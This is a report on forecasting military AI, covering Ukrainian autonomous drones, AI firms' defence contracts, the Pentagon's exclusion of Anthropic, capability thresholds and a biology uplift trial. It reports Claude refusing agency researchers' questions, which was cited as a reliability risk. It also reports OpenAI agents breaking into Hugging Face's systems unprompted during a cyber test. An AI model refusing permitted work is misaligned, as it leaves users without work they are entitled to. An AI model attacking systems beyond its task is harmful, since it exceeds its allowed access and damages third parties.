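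Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, warned in 2026 that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as the next year. This forecast will be harder to score than the earlier ones. The word "could" makes it too vague to count by the standards Miller applied to the old nuclear estimates, and "lead decisions" might describe anything from Maven to the V2U.

### Which signs came before fielding?

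None of the usual indicators could have warned of the Phalanx or the Harpy, because the public debate about autonomous weapons began decades later. For AI-guided weapons, the signs appeared in this order:

| Indicator | Dated sign | What followed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Directive 3000.09, November 2012 | Reported use in Libya, March 2020; Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | 7 years; over 13 years |
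| UN talks | States set up an expert group in 2013 | The same two events | About 7 and 13 years |
| Exports | Kargu-2 possibly operating in Libya, January 2020 | Reported attack, March 2020 | 2 months |
| Research budgets | Estimated world military spending on AI doubled from 2022 to 2023 | Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in 2024 | About 1 year |
| Tests | Russia's Tyuvik drone first shown and tested, June 2024 | Serial production, May 2025 | 11 months |

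Directive 3000.09 gave the most warning of autonomous weapons. It showed that the Pentagon took them seriously enough to write rules for them, but it pointed to the United States, and the best-documented strike was Russian. Ukraine went ahead without a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Whether a country has a written policy may depend more on its bureaucracy than on its plans.

Budgets have a similar weakness, since world totals can't show who will field a weapon first. The Belfer Center cites estimates of $4.6 billion worldwide in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, with $38.8 billion expected by 2028, or growth of about 33% a year from 2023. These totals also include logistics and planning software, and part of the increase may have been a response to the war in Ukraine rather than a sign that it was coming.

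Tests were the most useful sign, because they identified a country and a type of weapon less than a year ahead. The Tyuvik, however, only finishes an attack on a target its operator has chosen. In wartime, armies can also test weapons in combat, as happened in Zaporizhzhia, and such tests give the people under attack no advance warning. Kryzhanivska reports that analysts see Russia's recent daytime attacks partly as a way to train and calibrate autonomous systems.

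Exports of finished weapons gave little warning in Libya, where the Kargu-2 had arrived in breach of an arms embargo. Component sales are even less informative. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia doesn't sell the drone's computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets. Many civilian robots need the same part, so buying it is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes was.

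States' positions in the UN talks only partly match the weapons they have fielded. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russian and Israeli opposition fits what those countries have built. But Ukraine, one of the heaviest users of AI-guided drones, was among the states that supported or would accept a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The states also took these positions after the weapons were in use, too late to give advance warning.

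The conference needed consensus and settled for two more years of work on an instrument that may or may not be binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). A government risks little by supporting a treaty it expects others to block, which is another reason not to infer much from a vote.

### Why there was no decision to detect

A nuclear programme normally requires someone senior to approve a large, secret expense. Ukraine's move toward autonomy had no comparable moment. Officers and manufacturers shared a broad aim of taking soldiers out of direct combat, but CSIS found no written strategy, so a spy looking for the order would have found nothing. Engineers automated one function at a time, and each change solved an immediate problem:

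- at first the pilot flew the drone all the way to the target;
- then the pilot marked a target and software finished the approach;
- recognition software began to point out vehicles for the pilot to choose from;
- on some drones, the operator now sends the drone to an area and software looks for targets there.

A drone meets the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon if its software finds a target and attacks it without anyone's approval. A drone that finds targets for a person to approve already has the camera, computer and recognition software it needs to do this. The head of the company behind the Lupynis says the company's kind of technology can let a drone choose a target autonomously, although its testers insist that people make that choice. Kallenborn calls autonomy "a matter of programming", and a software update could remove the approval step without anyone outside the unit seeing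 it.

Manufacturers also sell these functions as separate modules that fit several kinds of drone. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls the result "task-level autonomy", which covers tracking, assisted navigation, terminal guidance and locking on by camera. Forecasting each function separately would make more sense than asking when "autonomous weapons" will arrive.

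Observers could still see some smaller decisions, such as Ukraine's order for 10,000 drones. The designers' decision to leave out the antenna revealed more, because it ruled out human control after launch. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The missing antenna is a rare exception, although investigators could see it only after the drone had crashed.

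### Did war or technology set the pace?

The timing of adoption supports the case for wartime pressure. If Kaspersen was right that the parts existed in 2016, armies had the technical means for about eight years before Ukraine began buying AI-guided drones in quantity. By then, Ukraine was fighting a war in which jamming made ordinary drones miss most of the time, and it had fewer soldiers than its enemy. Shekhovtsov, in *Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, considers jamming the main driver of drone development on both sides.

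Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, run them on cheap chips and borrow from open-source software. They don't need the large models behind commercial chatbots, so AI companies' own limits on autonomous weapons would have made little difference, and progress at the leading AI laboratories would have been a poor guide for forecasters.

Wartime pressure can't easily explain when each autonomous function appeared in Ukraine, because the pressure was high throughout. Russia invaded in February 2022, and Ukraine was short of soldiers from the start, but it demonstrated machine vision only two years later. CSIS gives immature technology, AI in particular, as the primary reason full autonomy had not reached the battlefield by early 2025. Sensors failed in bad weather, and software lost fast or camouflaged targets. As recognition improved, its range grew from 300 metres to an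 average of about one kilometre in combat.

Pressure also doesn't determine which solution an army will choose. Both sides fitted some drones with a long fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed and leaves the pilot in control until impact. If the cable had been lighter and longer, demand for autonomy might have been much lower. The Harpy also shows that a country can develop an autonomous weapon for one well-defined type of target without a war of attrition.

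Wartime pressure was probably the better predictor of who would adopt these weapons on a large scale, while technical progress probably better predicted when each function would arrive. But almost all the evidence comes from one war between two armies that study each other's wreckage, so the two armies are closer to one case than to two. Many other armies have been desperate without building such weapons, so a forecaster who treated every hard-pressed army since 2015 as a likely adopter would have been wrong about most of them.

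## AI companies and military work: how well policies and contracts predicted the change

The large AI companies' rules on military use hardly affect Ukraine's drone makers, but they matter more for software that analyses intelligence and proposes targets, which armies often buy from commercial firms. Several leading American developers went from refusing military work to selling it within a few years. Their published rules gave only a rough idea of when this would happen, even though these companies look easier to forecast than governments because they publish what customers may do with their models and the Pentagon announces its larger contracts.

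### How the rules changed

The public learned in March 2018 that Google was working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned. Tech Brew (2022) reports that the programme could eventually have earned Google up to $250 million a year. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

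| Date | Company | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Google | Leaves Maven and pledges not to build AI for weapons |
| December 2022 | Google | Wins a share of a Pentagon cloud contract |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Drops "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Lets selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyse foreign intelligence |
| November 2024 | Meta | Opens its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors |
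| December 2024 | OpenAI | Agrees to work with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones |
| February 2025 | Google | Removes its pledge on weapons |
| June 2025 | OpenAI | Signs a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Each signs a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million |

OpenAI's old policy had separately banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new one still banned using its services to develop weapons, but no longer excluded armies as customers. OpenAI said it wanted to permit work such as the cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

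Meta's licence for Llama had also banned military use, but the company made an exception for the United States and some allies. The ban had restrained Meta's own customers more than it had restrained a foreign army. Anyone can download Llama, and a few days before the exception Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older version.

When Google removed its pledge, two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Elon Musk's company xAI had no published ban on military work.

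Google's 2018 pledge, which lasted until 2025, still allowed it to do defence work. In November 2021 Google was seeking part of a large Pentagon cloud contract, similar to one it had abandoned in 2018 (Carpenter, 2021). Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that it would share the $9 billion deal with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. This did not break the pledge, since computing and storage are not weapons. Google was one of the Pentagon's cloud suppliers for the last 26 of the pledge's 80 months.

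### Supplying an army and building a dangerous weapon

Most of what these companies sell to armies is far from being a weapon. A $200 million contract might pay for software that summarizes maintenance manuals or plans deliveries. Maven is closer to being one, because its output can lead to an air strike, and OpenAI's work with Anduril contributes to a system that shoots down drones.

None of the deals in the table is for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. So a contract shows that a company has decided to supply an army, but it is much weaker evidence of whether anyone is using AI to build a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Counting contracts mainly measures how fast armies adopt AI.

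The reverse mistake, assuming that a contract for office tools means the army will use them only for office work, is also possible. An army can adapt general software for military purposes after buying it. In the earlier stages of weaponization, the supplier may not know whether it has sold an office tool or a military one.

### Counting the months from policy to contract

If companies relax their rules before they sell to armies, a forecaster might try to learn the usual delay. Here are the delays after each company relaxed its rules, counted in calendar months:

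| Company | Rules relaxed | First deal with a defence contractor | Delay | First direct Pentagon contract after the change | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January 2024 | December 2024 | 11 | June 2025 | 17 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | November 2024 | 5 | July 2025 | 13 |
| Meta | November 2024 | The same day | 0 | None in the 2025 awards | – |
| Google | February 2025 | – | – | July 2025 | 5 |

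The three delays between a change of policy and a direct contract average 11.7 months. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about three months before the change of policy to 27 months after it. That is already too wide to be useful, and the calculation wrongly assumes that the three delays are independent.

The same Pentagon office awarded all three contracts within four weeks, on dates it chose. The delays between policy change and contract differ because the companies changed their policies at different times. If the office had awarded the contracts six months later, every delay would have been six months longer. The three delays are therefore closer to one observation of a Pentagon purchasing schedule than to three observations of how companies behave.

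The results also depend on which events are chosen. If the cloud deal counts as Google's first defence contract after its pledge, the contract came 26 months before the policy change. OpenAI also joined a DARPA cybersecurity competition in August 2023, five months before it dropped its ban. A company may rewrite its rules because it is already discussing a contract. The new wording then reflects a decision more than it predicts one, but it is still a useful sign for outsiders, who don't hear the discussions.

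To estimate how much a policy change raises the chance of a contract, a forecaster would also need to compare the companies that relaxed their rules with several similar companies that kept their bans, and hardly any leading American developers did. Three of the four companies that relaxed their rules had a direct contract by July 2025, but so did xAI, which had no rule to relax.

### The dispute over Claude

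Anthropic's case showed that a contract doesn't settle what an army may do with a model. The company had relaxed its rules and signed a contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic still wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States.

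On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In it he told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI within 180 days, and to use models without company policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy was a much better warning of the coming dispute than anything in the companies' own documents. In February Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, and on 3 March, 53 days after the strategy was issued, the department barred the company's products from defence contracts as a supply-chain risk.

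The department acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, one law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a sensitive system, while the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers manipulation by "any person".

A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic under the first law, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled against the company under the second law by two votes to one, holding that a supplier can be a risk without intending any harm.

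Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that the majority accepted. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds facts that weaken the department's case. Anthropic had fixed the refusals, and the government no longer claimed that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

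The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive, though both reviewed the same record. The California judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington majority found that the order followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its public advocacy.

The second designation remains in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to treat it as binding. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse.

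Two days later there was still no ruling, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He argues that since 2018 the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases. Those reversals are relevant, but calculating a base rate also requires the number of similar rulings that the court left alone.

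Excluding Anthropic did not immediately end the military's use of Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the models were also used in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. If both reports are right, the company that refused the Pentagon's terms also supplied models used in military operations.

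### The case for defence work and the case against

Officials argue that the law and an elected government, not a supplier's terms of service, should decide how an army fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He pointed out that most of the companies in a defence department's supply chain develop weapons. He thinks it reasonable to call a company a risk if neither the department nor those suppliers can use its product for their main work. His description of the terms is broader than the two limits Anthropic had negotiated over, and it is hard to reconcile with the reported uses in Iran and Venezuela. But the worry about reliability doesn't depend on his description, because a commander who has planned around a piece of software has a problem if it doesn't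 carry out an instruction.

Companies justify military work partly by pointing to rivals. If China's army will use the best AI it can get, an American company that stays out weakens its own side without making the world more peaceful. Google's executives made a version of this argument in 2025. Some of the work is also defensive, such as protecting soldiers from drones. And a company may see no conflict between military work and its purpose. Fortune (2019) reports that Matt Zeiler, whose company Clarifai also worked on Maven, considered the project part of a mission to accelerate human progress through better AI.

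Critics answer that engineers can't control where such work leads. Liz O'Sullivan, a Clarifai employee, realized after talking to friends and colleagues that the company's technology could end up in autonomous weapons. In January 2019 she wrote to Zeiler on behalf of a group of staff, asking him to commit to ethical limits. She resigned the day after he said at a meeting that Clarifai would probably supply technology for such weapons. Nasr, a Microsoft worker, helped start a campaign against the company's business with the Israeli military. In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* reports that Microsoft dismissed him after he organized a vigil in October 2024. Such workers think they share responsibility for the deaths their software helps cause.

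A promise to use a model only lawfully also permits a great deal. It would not exclude autonomous weapons, which American policy doesn't prohibit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026 that current models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, and that AI could combine scattered data, much of which the government may legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

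Other critics doubt that Silicon Valley ever abandoned the military. Tech Inquiry, a group that studies government contracts, found that among well-known technology companies, only Facebook, Apple and Twitter seemed to be staying out of major military and police work. In its view, talk of a dangerous rift served to pressure companies into signing contracts.

For a forecaster, the most important fact may be how little one company's refusal changes what the military gets. Maven continued after Google left, and OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within days of Anthropic's refusal. A company's principles can therefore help a forecaster predict that company's actions fairly well but be of little use for predicting the Pentagon's. A refusal can still affect the price, the delay or the terms that the next company accepts.

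### Other signs that might have given warning

Government demand probably gave the best warning of when contracts would come. Fortune (2024) counted nearly 323 companies working on AI for the Pentagon, about 20% more than in 2021 and 2022, and the value of the contracts had risen by the same proportion. That growth came before OpenAI and Google signed, but it could not show which companies would sign. The wording of companies' policies was more useful for that.

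Hiring former officials is a less reliable sign. By 2021 Google employed one man from the Air Force's AI work and another from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, and it won its share of the cloud contract the next year. But Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had chaired that board since 2016, and Google still withdrew from Maven in 2018. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. This was a year before its contract but five months after it changed its policy, so an attentive reader would have learned little from the appointment.

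Companies rarely publish how many of their staff hold security clearances, but job advertisements that require them are public. Clearances show that a company can do secret work, but not which orders it will accept. Claude, for example, was running on classified systems before the department excluded Anthropic.

Employee protests predicted companies' decisions about military work well in 2018 but have predicted them poorly since. Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, said in 2021 that the protesters had caught Google's leaders "flat-footed" the first time. Fortune (2026) reports that Google has since cracked down on internal communication and closed many of its mailing lists, while industry-wide layoffs have left workers with less leverage. Abdalla, in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, finds that such campaigns now succeed less often,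 partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that they can't cancel under pressure from staff.

The protests in 2026 were also smaller than those in 2018. Early in the year, workers at Google and OpenAI circulated a letter asking their employers to adopt Anthropic's two limits. AI CERTs, a company that sells training certificates, reports between 220 and 450 signatures. Google employees objected to a new Pentagon contract that spring, but their objections did not have the effect they had in 2018. Protest is also a late indicator, because employees usually learn of a contract after the company has signed it or is close to signing.

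There is little evidence that investors pushed companies either way. Anthropic says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, yet in November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing so far. It should have had trouble raising money if investors had strongly disliked its refusal. The shares fell towards their offer price the next morning, around the time Michael was calling the company a risk on television. They had already dropped from their first-day high before he spoke, so one can't tell how much of the fall he caused.

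### What Foretell's forecasters expected

In August 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, asked forecasters about the relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. Anyone who registered on Foretell, CSET's forecasting platform, could give probabilities. *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021) describes the method. CSET first interviewed people from the Pentagon, industry and universities, and used their answers to break the topic into 19 measurable questions. It then compared the forecasts of 17 insiders from these groups with the crowd's. By 4 November, 382 people had made more than 2,700 forecasts.

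Ten of the 17 insiders expected the relationship to improve over the next five years, five expected no change and two expected it to worsen. They agreed about most of the causes. Fourteen thought more Chinese military aggression would bring the two sides closer, and 13 thought more protests in Silicon Valley would push them apart.

The questions closest to the subject of military AI, and what became of them, were these:

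| Question | Insiders | Crowd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US military acknowledge an attack on a person by an autonomous drone in the next year? | 10% | 17% | Voided |
| Will staff at one of five big technology companies protest against its Pentagon work in the next year? | 46% | 25% | Suspended |
| How much will the Pentagon's contracts with those five be worth in the year to mid-2024? | $1.6 billion | $1.4 billion | Voided |
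| How many Defense Innovation Unit prototypes will lead to large purchases in 2023? | 14.8 | 19.6 | Ended, never settled |

The five companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft. *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* (Page and Aiken, 2021) shows that the insiders' answers on protests averaged 46% but ranged from 8% to 95%. The average mostly reflects disagreement within the group.

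The contract question failed because the platform lost access to the commercial database it needed, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the combined annual dollar amount of DoD contracts* (2021). The drone question closed the same month, January 2022, when Foretell became part of a larger programme called INFER. INFER later became the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since shut down and left a read-only archive, so the institutions that were supposed to score the long-range questions no longer operate.

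The forecasts can still be roughly scored. The United States is not publicly known to have acknowledged an autonomous drone attack on a person in 2022. If that question had resolved "no", the insiders' Brier score would have been 0.01 and the crowd's about 0.03. On the protest question, a "no" would have given the insiders 0.21 and the crowd 0.06, and a "yes" would have given them 0.29 and 0.56. The missing answer matters most on the protest question because the two groups' scores would have differed more. Google and Amazon workers did protest in September 2022, but their protest would not have counted because it was against a contract with Israel.

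Forecasts on a related question, the five companies' revenue, are easier to check. Both groups' forecasts were far too high, though the crowd's was closer. For the year to mid-2024, the insiders expected $2.5 trillion and the crowd expected $2.3 trillion, but the companies' own accounts add up to about $1.7 trillion. RAND Forecasting Initiative resolved an earlier round of the question at $1.468 trillion for the year to mid-2022, so revenue would have had to grow by 25% a year for the next two years to reach even the crowd's figure.

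Even with the database, the contract question would have measured only part of the business, because it counted only money the Pentagon had formally committed. That came to $878 million in the year to March 2021. Gonzalez cites an estimate that American military and intelligence agencies awarded at least $28 billion to Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet from 2018 to 2022, which averages $5.6 billion a year, more than six times as much. Both figures may be correct, because the larger one includes intelligence agencies and the full value of awards. The full value can be much larger than the amount committed. OpenAI's 2025 contract, for example, had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon committed about $2 million at signing.

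OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts would not have counted in any case, because the question covered only the five big companies. Foretell's *Issue Campaigns* lists an employee of OpenAI and one of Anthropic among the insiders CSET consulted. Measuring Silicon Valley by its largest firms made sense in 2021, but four years later the two companies received two of the Pentagon's four $200 million contracts for advanced AI.

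## Danger thresholds set by AI companies and what they predict

AI companies have rules about which customers they will supply. The leading developers also publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has to add safeguards to a model. When a company announces that a model has crossed a threshold, the announcement gives a public date for a gain in capability. Intelligence agencies could rarely date such gains in secret weapons programmes. But the announcement is evidence only of the model's abilities, and the nuclear record shows that capability can reveal little about what people will do.

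### From an imagined harm to a safeguard

A threshold policy has four parts: a harm, an ability that would let someone cause it, tests for that ability, and the safeguards required once a model has it. Anthropic calls such rules "if-then" commitments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers terrorist attacks with known biological or chemical agents. A model reaches the framework's "High" level if it can give people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making such an agent than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI must then have strong protections against misuse in place before it releases the model.

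The next level, "Critical", requires safeguards even while the company is still developing the model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also defines two levels for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Company and field | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: helps people with basic training make known agents | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job without people |
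| OpenAI, cyber | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic training make or obtain, and use, weapons that could cause a catastrophe | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19 |

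OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for its upper threshold, compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model released in 2026 can therefore cross a threshold even if it adds almost nothing to what rival models already offer. In that case, the danger has grown since the baseline year but did not jump when the model was released.

OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and if OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. It lists nuclear weapons as a research topic without a threshold. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the framework doesn't call for tests of whether a model can help develop autonomous weapons or powerful explosives. Drones like those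 in Ukraine could therefore spread to many more armies without any model crossing an OpenAI threshold.

Outsiders have proposed thresholds too. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, observed that companies had published theirs with little explanation of how they chose them. He suggested that a good "tripwire" should rest on a plausible account of how the harm would happen, involve potential damage in the tens of billions of dollars or more, call for safeguards that are hard to build, be specific enough to test, and concern an ability that might appear fairly soon. His six candidates were the ability to:

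- guide a non-expert through producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon;
- help a state programme with moderate resources deploy far more damaging weapons of that kind;
- make professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect;
- greatly strengthen the cyber operations of a state programme with moderate resources;
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws;
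- automate or greatly speed up AI research.

Two of the six thresholds concern states, which could matter a good deal for proliferation. A government that wants a weapon but lacks specialists is closer than a lone amateur to the capable but unfinished programmes in the nuclear cases.

Karnofsky also explains why test results are easier to interpret when a model does badly. A model that can't answer biology exam questions almost certainly can't guide an amateur through a long project, so an easy test is enough to clear it, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to guide one. He therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having a model take an amateur through a harmless task of comparable difficulty. Even a model that passed might not raise the risk outside the laboratory, but he thinks a company should act as if it might, because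 no better test would be available.

### How firm are the promises?

Coggins and his co-authors doubt that OpenAI's thresholds can predict even the company's own behaviour. Its chief executive can reject the recommendations of its safety advisers. A committee of the board oversees such decisions, but he was helping to lead that committee when they wrote their paper. They conclude that safety measures are requested but not required under the framework.

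Anthropic has made its promises more conditional. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it cannot commit to following the recommendations unless others do too. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development.

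Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels". Level names are not comparable across companies. OpenAI calls the higher of its two levels "critical", whereas Google uses "critical capability level" for its thresholds in general, so a count of companies that have reached a "critical" level would be meaningless.

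### Cyber: seven months from High to Critical

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that by 18 August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had put any model at that level.

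American intelligence agencies use "cannot rule out" for something unlikely but serious. OpenAI used the phrase 25 days before a positive finding. One case isn't enough to assign the phrase a probability, but companies have a reason to use it differently from the agencies, since they may want to start adding safeguards before they are sure. Ruling out a threshold can also be difficult. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that doing so confidently for one of its thresholds for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

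A forecaster could not have predicted the seven months between High and Critical from a trend in the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. Suppose, with an invented figure, that this length doubles every four months. In seven months it would double 1.75 times, making the tasks a little over three times as long. That trend would have been a good reason to expect a large improvement by September, but it could not have supplied a date for "Critical", because OpenAI defines its levels by what a model can break into, not by how long the work takes. Forecasters also have only one interval between High and Critical to learn from.

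OpenAI had fairly direct evidence for the finding. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but the company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. These tests are much closer to the harm in question than a biology exam is to an epidemic, because the model does the work itself on the kind of software an attacker would target.

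The Critical threshold poorly predicted what OpenAI would do next. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's post, had complained that the company hadn't yet worked out its response to that level. OpenAI did pause some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back certain larger runs for longer. But it attributes the two-week pause to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a cyber test. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. The halt clause let OpenAI decide when the condition had been met, so it was weak evidence that a long halt would follow.

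The Hugging Face incident also shows that real intrusions can happen below the highest threshold. Astra was not involved, so the agents were running on models OpenAI had not rated Critical. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so a forecaster watching only for malicious users would have missed the attack. The incident fell far short of what OpenAI calls severe harm, so it doesn't prove the threshold is in the wrong place.

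### Biology: a wide gap between two thresholds

Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, are far apart. To reach CB-2, a model must let a team with millions of dollars and members with recent doctorates from leading universities do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. A model could save such a team a great deal of time and still be below the threshold. The range between CB-1 and CB-2 would therefore include models of very different usefulness to a state programme.

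Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. In March 2025 it added one for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for new weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the May change. Someone who forecast in April that Anthropic would cross CB-2 by the end of the year was using a definition that had changed by June. Such a forecast needs to name the version of the policy, just as a nuclear forecast needs to name the stage.

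Two people can use equally capable models and get very different help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two forms of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Because the underlying ability is the same, anyone estimating the risk needs to know who can get Mythos and whether Fable's safeguards are working. Safeguards can fail, and the thresholds a model has crossed don't show when they have. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filters for biological weapons were off for 11 months in one channel, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors.

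### What 153 novices managed in a laboratory

The most direct public test of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with minimal laboratory experience. They gave 76 participants access to the internet and 77 access to the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that together model the work of producing a virus.

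The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. Models that beat experts on written biology tests gave these novices no detectable advantage in completing the tasks.

This doesn't establish that the models were useless. With nine successes in total, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had truly doubled the rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. Some of the other results favour AI:

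- On growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded and 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of significance.
- The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

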